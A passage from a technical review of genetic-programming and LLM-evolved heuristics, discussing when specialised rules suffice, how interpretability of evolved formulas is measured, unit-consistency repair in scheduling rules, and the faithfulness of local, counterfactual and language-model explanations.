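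Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim for transfer between problem classes in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs*. Their system, MECo, evolves rules for several classes together, so that ideas from one class can be used in rules for another. It then applies a selected set of rules to new classes without further search. On these new classes, it outperformed the strongest competing method in each family of problems. Such transfer failed in the cut-selection study, but each rule there had evolved for a single class.

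### When a specialised rule is enough

Many users do not need a general rule. In *Automatic heuristic generation with genetic programming*, Burke, Hyde and colleagues (2007) argue that performance over all possible bin-packing problems matters only to someone who faces a representative sample of them, whereas a real user often packs items from one particular distribution. They show that, depending on the training problems, GP can produce rules that compete with handwritten ones over a range of problems or rules that excel on a narrow subset.

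In *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming*, Burke, Hyde and colleagues distinguish reusable heuristics, which need testing on a second set of problems, from disposable ones, which are used only on the problems they evolved on and so don't need to generalise.

This is a good defence of FunSearch's Weibull rule, which is excellent on the problems it was built for. But a specialised rule should have to beat other specialised rules, not only a general one like best fit. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on packing items from these distributions, so there was no specialised rule to compare with FunSearch's until they wrote one. Their rule gives at least the same benefit as FunSearch on both distributions. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that one FunSearch experiment costs $800–1,400.

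Maudet and colleagues likewise recommend their evolved rules to people who repeatedly solve large collections of problems from one family. The collection must be large enough for the time saved to exceed the time spent on training. On the network-flow problems, fifteen training runs of 64,000 solves, at about 3.5 seconds each, take 3.4 million seconds of processor time. The evolved rule saves 2.6 seconds per problem of test size, so it makes up the training time after about 1.3 million problems. For maximum satisfiability, where it saves 36 seconds per problem, the number is about 110,000. A user with spare computers overnight and tight deadlines during the day might accept a much higher number, and larger problems could lower it.

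The defence also depends on future problems resembling past ones. A factory that buys machines or takes on more work can leave the training distribution without anyone noticing. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the decision points of new and old problems to predict whether a rule will still work. Before trusting the evolved rule, a user could run any standard rule on the new problems to record their decision points, then recalculate the partial derivatives at those points to check whether the old explanation still applies.

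## Whether people can understand evolved rules

An explanation that still holds on new problems helps only if somebody can understand it. Researchers often call evolved rules interpretable, but they may mean any of three things:

- People can print the formula and read its symbols.
- People can compute its output by hand.
- People can predict which option the rule will choose and say why that choice makes sense.

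The cut-selection rule (d − √eff) / nvi easily passes the first two tests, since it has only six symbols and a reader can score a cut with a calculator. But few readers would see from the formula that it tends to favour strongly violated cuts at the root of the search tree and barely violated ones below it. It is also unclear why this pattern should help the solver.

In the bin-packing studies described earlier, Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the word in roughly the first sense, and Herrmann and Pallez use it in the third. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) is closest to the second sense. It uses two established ideas, simulatability and decomposability. A formula is simulatable if a person can reproduce its output in a reasonable time, and decomposable if its inputs, constants and partial calculations each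 make sense on their own.

A person can understand a rule in either sense without understanding it in the other. The nested exponential in the network-flow rule is awkward to compute by hand, but someone who knows that the rule ranks most cuts by efficacy can predict most of its rankings.

### Keeping rules short

One way to get an understandable rule is to constrain the search, usually by limiting the rule's size, measured as the number of nodes in its tree. A program can count nodes instantly on any problem, and limiting them also limits bloat. In *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair*, the appointment-scheduling study described earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that rules with fewer nodes take less work to follow by hand.

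Without strong pressure to keep them short, evolved rules are often too long for people to understand. *Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) used three versions of GP to evolve rules for scheduling observation satellites, with ten runs in each of 16 scenarios. Most of the best rules had between 20 and 60 nodes, compared with six in the lot-sizing rule −N_nonz / (dcd × eff).

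A search can treat size and performance as separate objectives instead of fixing a size limit in advance. It returns a Pareto front, the set of rules that no other rule beats on one objective without being worse on the other, and the user picks a compromise. Wang (2023) did this for vehicle routing in *Explainable Genetic Programming for Evolving Routing Policies* and describes the resulting rules as "much smaller, thus potentially more interpretable". Tian and colleagues use the same two criteria to decide which evolved rules to show a language model that makes scheduling decisions. They save the best rule of every generation from several runs, test them all on separate problems, and give priority to those with the best trade-offs.

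A smaller rule is only potentially easier to understand, because size counts a square root and a plus sign as equally difficult and doesn't reflect what the rule is used to decide. The rules (d − √eff) / nvi and −N_nonz / (dcd × eff) both have six nodes, but only the second can be summarized in one line.

More elaborate measures of a formula's structure can also miss important properties. *Can Explainability Metrics Improve Genetic Programming?* (Paul, Plump and colleagues, 2026) compared the trees of evolved policies for the puzzle game 2048. One measure counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, and a second identified the largest part they shared. Neither helped to predict how well a policy played. A measure based on the meaning of a policy's conditions and actions did correlate with performance, and the researchers used it to design a mutation operator that modestly improved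 the search. These results don't show that a person understands the policies.

### A formula for readability

Virgolin and colleagues surveyed people about formulas rather than assuming that shorter ones are clearer. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight four-option multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

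Four questions were about simulatability. One example gives the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and asks which of four numbers is closest to the output. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. Other questions asked respondents to choose the right graph. The four decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable varies over an interval, for example whether it stays bounded or becomes negative.

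The researchers recruited students and staff at their own institutes, and others through Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. For each kind of formula, the researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 60% of answers were correct and the average confidence was two thirds, the result was 0.4, or 40%. They grouped formulas with the same four structural counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. A linear model fitted to these gave

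interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

A nesting is one non-arithmetic operation directly inside another, such as the sine of a square root. Adding one more input with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Wrapping something in a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, or 8.6 if this creates a nesting. One nested function therefore lowers the score about as much as nine or ten extra additions.

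Here is the formula applied to three of the cut-selection rules, with each leading minus sign counted as an operation.

| Rule | Nodes | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nestings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot-sizing: −N_nonz / (dcd × eff) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.4 |
| Independent set: (d − √eff) / nvi | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 73.0 |
| Network flow: −(m + exp(exp(−N_int)) / eff) | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 63.0 |

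Unlike size, the formula separates the first two rules, but only because one contains a square root, which has little to do with why that rule is confusing. The network-flow rule gets the lowest score although its decisions are among the easiest to summarise. The respondents computed outputs and described curves but were not asked which of several options a formula would rank first, so the scores are weak evidence about the third kind of interpretability.

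The model is also rough. On data points left out of the fitting, it explained about 55% of the variation, with a mean error of 26%. It does not distinguish beginners from experts, because the survey had too few respondents to divide. It is also unreliable for long rules, because the survey's formulas had at most 31 nodes. It would give an arithmetic formula with 59 nodes a score of 52.8, only about ten points below the nine-node network-flow rule.

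Virgolin and colleagues then used the model as a second objective in GP, alongside prediction error, and compared this with minimising formula size. They made 50 runs on each of 13 datasets and compared formulas at the same position along the two Pareto fronts. Near the accurate end of the fronts, the formulas evolved with the survey model had significantly lower test errors on nine datasets.

This does not show that they were more accurate for the same difficulty, because formulas at the same position on two fronts can be very different. On a dataset about the noise from aircraft wings, the typical formula from the survey-based search had 13 nodes and an error of 0.519, compared with five nodes and 0.586 for the size-based search. The shorter formula also scored better on the survey model itself. Halfway along its front, the survey-based search also reached five nodes, with the same error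 of 0.586. The researchers judged the new formulas "arguably more interpretable" by looking at examples, and did not survey a second group of respondents about them.

### Letting the user steer

A single measure of interpretability doesn't account for differences between readers. An engineer who uses logarithms every day may find them clearer than a long chain of divisions. In 2021, Virgolin and others therefore built ML-PIE, in which the user compares pairs of formulas during the GP run and picks the one that is easier to interpret. A small neural network learns from these choices and scores the interpretability of every new formula. In their study, users tended to prefer ML-PIE's formulas to those from searches without personal feedback.

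Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 students of engineering, computer science and AI for a larger follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, with less encouraging results. The students gave feedback to personalise the search while GP evolved formulas for house prices and the heating needs of buildings. They then chose between the resulting formulas and predefined ones without knowing which were which. With only limited feedback to guide the search, the students tended to prefer the predefined formulas.

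Simulated users help to explain this. Nadizar and colleagues assumed that a person would give at most about 150 answers, but in the longest simulations, asking about the formulas the network was least sure of beat asking random questions only after 200–400 answers. Starting the network with 20 comparisons labelled by the survey formula helped at first, but a network without this head start caught up after 20–25 answers.

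Preference is also weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer is. People can prefer a formula because it looks familiar or tidy and still be wrong about what it does. The survey could detect such mistakes because its questions had right answers.

### Adding minutes to patients

A short formula can still make no physical sense. Suppose a consultation takes 21 minutes on average and a rule adds the patient's number, 3, to that time. The result, 24, has no meaningful unit. If the clinic records times in seconds, the same rule gives 1,260 + 3 = 1,263 seconds, or 21.05 minutes. How much time the patient's number adds therefore depends on the unit the clinic uses.

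In a scoring rule, this can change decisions. An example is D − (PT + W), the mutated rule from the beginning, where D is the time until a job is due, PT is its processing time and W is its importance. The job with the lowest score goes first.

| Job | D − PT | W | Score in minutes | Score in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 1 | 59 | 3,599 |
| B | 61 minutes | 4 | 57 | 3,656 |

In minutes, the machine takes the more important job B first. In seconds, importance hardly counts and it takes A.

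A formula is dimensionally consistent if it adds, subtracts and compares only quantities of the same kind. Changing the unit of time then multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. A program can check consistency by giving each input an exponent of time, 1 for a duration and 0 for a count or probability. Multiplication adds exponents, division subtracts them and a square root halves them. Addition, subtraction, max and min require equal exponents.

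Earlier systems enforced this in two ways, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Some forbid inconsistent formulas, which cuts off many routes through the search space. Others only discourage them, which leaves inconsistencies in the final rules. Zhang and colleagues let crossover and mutation combine anything, then repair each new formula:

1. Formulate the repair as an integer programme, with yes-or-no variables for replacing each node by one of another kind.
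2. Require every operation to have matching units and the whole formula to give the right unit.
3. Minimise the total cost of the replacements. Changing a node costs 1 divided by its depth, with the root at depth 1, so changes near the root cost more.
4. Choose the replacement inputs at random, favouring those that are common in the best rules so far.

If no set of replacements works, the program mutates the formula and tries again. It also keeps an archive of rules that no other rule beats on both cost and size. If two rules produce the same schedule, it keeps only the shorter.

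Suppose part of a formula is V + i, where V is the standard deviation of the consultation time and i is the patient's number, and the result must be a time. Replacing i with the mean consultation time M gives V + M and carries a penalty of 1/2, because i is at depth 2. Replacing the plus sign gives V × i and carries a penalty of 1. The program therefore chooses V + M or V + V, although V × i would have kept the part that varies between patients. A repair makes the units match but may remove what made the formula useful, and the next round of selection then has to filter out the formulas it made worse.

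In the 24 simulated clinics described earlier, the cost per patient is the average waiting time plus the doctor's idle time plus 1.5 times the overtime. A rule's dimension gap is the sum of the mismatches in its units.

| Method | Average cost | Dimension gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | 20.27 | 3.20 |
| GP with repair | 20.29 | 0 |
| Discouraging inconsistency (three methods) | 20.30 to 20.56 | 3.14 to 0.31 |
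| Forbidding inconsistency (two methods) | 20.67 and 21.06 | 0 |
| Best handmade rule | 20.82 | 0 |

Repair removed every mismatch with almost no loss of performance, whereas forbidding inconsistency raised the average cost by 2% and 4%. Zhang and colleagues say that the evolved rules beat the handmade ones in all 24 clinics, but their results show that in four of them the best handmade rule had a lower cost than the average evolved rule.

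The repaired rules were somewhat larger than those from standard GP, so improving one measure of interpretability made another slightly worse. Matching units are also a fairly weak requirement. One evolved rule contains i − PW − 1, where i is the patient's number and PW is the probability of walk-in patients. Subtracting a probability from a patient's number is as odd as adding it to a time, but the rule passes the unit check because both quantities have exponent 0. The study did not test whether doctors or receptionists could understand the rules. It based its case for interpretability on the units, rule size and the researchers' own reading of the schedules.

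### Explaining one ranking at a time

The other approach leaves a long rule as it is and adds a post-hoc explanation. Wang, Mei and Zhang (2022), in *Local Ranking Explanation for Genetic Programming Evolved Routing Policies*, apply this to vehicles that must serve a set of streets, for example to collect waste, without knowing in advance exactly how much each street will need. When a vehicle is ready for its next task, an evolved rule ranks the candidates. Most explanation methods describe a single prediction, but here the order of the candidates matters, so the explanation has to reproduce a ranking:

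1. Take one decision and record the inputs of every candidate task.
2. Let the evolved rule rank the candidates.
3. Look for a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, that ranks them in the same order.
4. Read off the weights to see which inputs mattered and in which direction.

A small change in the weights usually leaves a ranking unchanged, so a fitting program has no gradient to follow. *Explaining Genetic Programming-Evolved Routing Policies for Uncertain Capacitated Arc Routing Problems* (Wang, Mei and Zhang, 2024) therefore uses particle swarm optimisation. This method starts with many sets of weights and repeatedly moves each set partly towards its own best earlier values and partly towards the best values reached by any set.

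The 2022 study found that in most decision situations the linear models behaved consistently with the original rule and were highly correlated with it. The explanations for the other decisions were less faithful, and users need to know which decisions those are. Wang's thesis proposes two measures of an explanation's quality, which could warn users if they were shown with every explanation.

But even a perfect match can mislead, as the previous section's factory rule, WIQ + (NIQ × PT), can illustrate. WIQ is the work waiting at a machine, NIQ is the number of operations waiting there, and PT is the new operation's processing time. The new operation goes to the machine with the lowest score. The last three columns show possible linear explanations of one invented decision.

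| Machine | WIQ | NIQ | PT | Evolved rule | WIQ + 5 × PT | PT alone | 10 × PT − WIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 | 10 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 20 | 120 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 30 | 150 | 210 | 30 | 240 |

All three explanations give exactly the right ranking. In the first, the work waiting in a machine's queue (WIQ) counts against the machine, in the second it is irrelevant, and in the third it counts in the machine's favour. Only the first has the direction right, since the partial derivative of the evolved rule with respect to WIQ is 1 everywhere. Ranking more candidates would rule out more sets of weights, but a vehicle near the end of its route may have only a few tasks to choose from. Because the original formula is available, a program could compare the signs of an explanation's weights with the signs of the formula's slopes.

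To describe the rule as a whole, Wang and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group similar explanations from many decisions. For the factory rule, one group might cover quiet periods and another busy ones. This is better than one average for all decisions, but the user must still work out which group a new decision belongs to. If the individual explanations in a group are ambiguous, the group will be ambiguous too.

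### Why another option lost

People often want to know why a rule did not choose the option they expected. Wang, Mei and Zhang (2024) address this in *A Preliminary Counterfactual Explanation Method for Genetic Programming-Evolved Rules* with counterfactual explanations, which describe how a rejected option would have to differ for the rule to select it. They adapt optimisation methods to find these changes, propose measures of their quality, and use the results to estimate how important each input is.

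In the table above, machine C would be chosen over A if its processing time fell below 10 minutes. Machine B would be chosen if its waiting work fell below 70 minutes. Reducing B's processing time alone would not be enough, because even at zero B would score 100 against A's 90. A dispatcher could therefore have got this job assigned to B by clearing part of its queue, but not by upgrading the machine to work faster.

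A program can easily check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the original rule again. But the changed option may be unrealistic, because related inputs such as efficacy and normalised violation rarely change separately. Many different changes may also reverse the same decision, so someone has to choose which to show.

### Explanations in words

Some users will not want weights or thresholds at all. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses a language model, ChatGPT 4.0, before and after a GP run for factory scheduling. Before the run, the model receives some good evolved rules, the meanings of their inputs and the user's goals. It describes patterns in the rules and writes new rules for the starting population. GP then runs as usual, without calling the model in every generation, which would be slow and expensive. After the run, the model describes the best rule in words.

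Over 30 runs in each of six settings, GP with the starting rules produced significantly better final rules than ordinary GP in three settings and about equal ones in the others. At a utilisation of 0.85, for example, jobs spent an average of 564.8 in the factory, compared with 571.0 under ordinary GP. Results also varied less between runs in all six settings.

This does not show that the model understood the rules. EvoSpeak started with the benefit of earlier evolution, while ordinary GP started from random formulas. Copying the old rules directly into the starting population might have worked as well, but the study did not test this. When the model was given rules for reducing the time jobs spend in the factory, it avoided inputs related to due dates. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned which inputs were relevant, but it could also have avoided them because the rules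 it was copying rarely used them.

For the explanations, the study promises a qualitative assessment of their clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the rule's logic. It reports no participants and no measure of fidelity. What it prints is an example of the model's analysis, and checking this against the formulas beside it turns up several problems:

- The model says that one rule "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The rule contains transport time but not slack, and no other due-date input either.
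- It says that another rule balances waiting time, job weight and remaining work. It does not mention that the rule contains NIQ − NIQ, which is always zero, so the branches multiplied by it do nothing.
- It says that MWT − W favours machines that have been idle longer, where MWT is a machine's waiting time and W a job's weight. This can be true when the program is choosing a machine. When a machine is choosing a job, MWT is the same for every job, and only the weight affects the ranking.

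Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may introduce inaccuracies. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would sound just as convincing. A program can check that every input named in the explanation appears in the formula and changes at least one decision. It can also compare the claimed direction of each input's effect with the partial derivatives. A more demanding check is to give a person or a second language model the explanation without the formula, ask for decisions in new situations, and count how many match the rule's decisions.

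### Constraining or explaining

A constrained rule is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Constraining rules may worsen their performance, but the evidence suggests that the loss is often small. Dimension repair raised the average cost by less than 0.1%, and the earlier pruning experiments and the argument about Rashomon sets also suggest a small loss. Constraints can still worsen performance substantially if they block the search, as the two methods that forbade mismatched units show.

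Adding an explanation doesn't reduce a rule's performance, and it works for rules already in use. But the explanation can misdescribe the rule, and errors are most likely where the rule is most complicated, which is where people need help. If one simple model reproduced all of a rule's decisions, it would make sense to use that model instead of the rule. Local explanations don't make the rule redundant in this way, because each decision gets its own linear model. They are therefore most useful for rules that no single short formula can replace. It seems sensible, then, to try a constrained search first and explain a long rule only if it performs clearly better.

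Few of these studies tested people. Virgolin and colleagues checked whether people's answers were correct, and Nadizar and colleagues recorded people's preferences. *SRBench++* (2025), a benchmark of 12 symbolic regression programs, adds interpretation by domain experts. All three deal with formulas that predict numbers, not with rules that choose between options. Claims that people can understand evolved heuristics rest on proxies such as size, matching units and agreement between rankings, or on examples that the researchers interpreted themselves. A direct test would show schedulers a rule or its explanation, then ask them to predict and justify the rule's choices in new situations. It would also need a comparison group given no explanation, since an experienced scheduler might guess many of the choices anyway.

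Neither approach settles which of several equally good rules to explain. Two of Xu and Neumann's best pairs of factory rules produced mostly different routing decisions, so faithful explanations of them would lead to different advice. Shortness or clarity is a good reason to use one rule over another, but it isn't evidence that every good solution to the problem must make the same choices as that rule.
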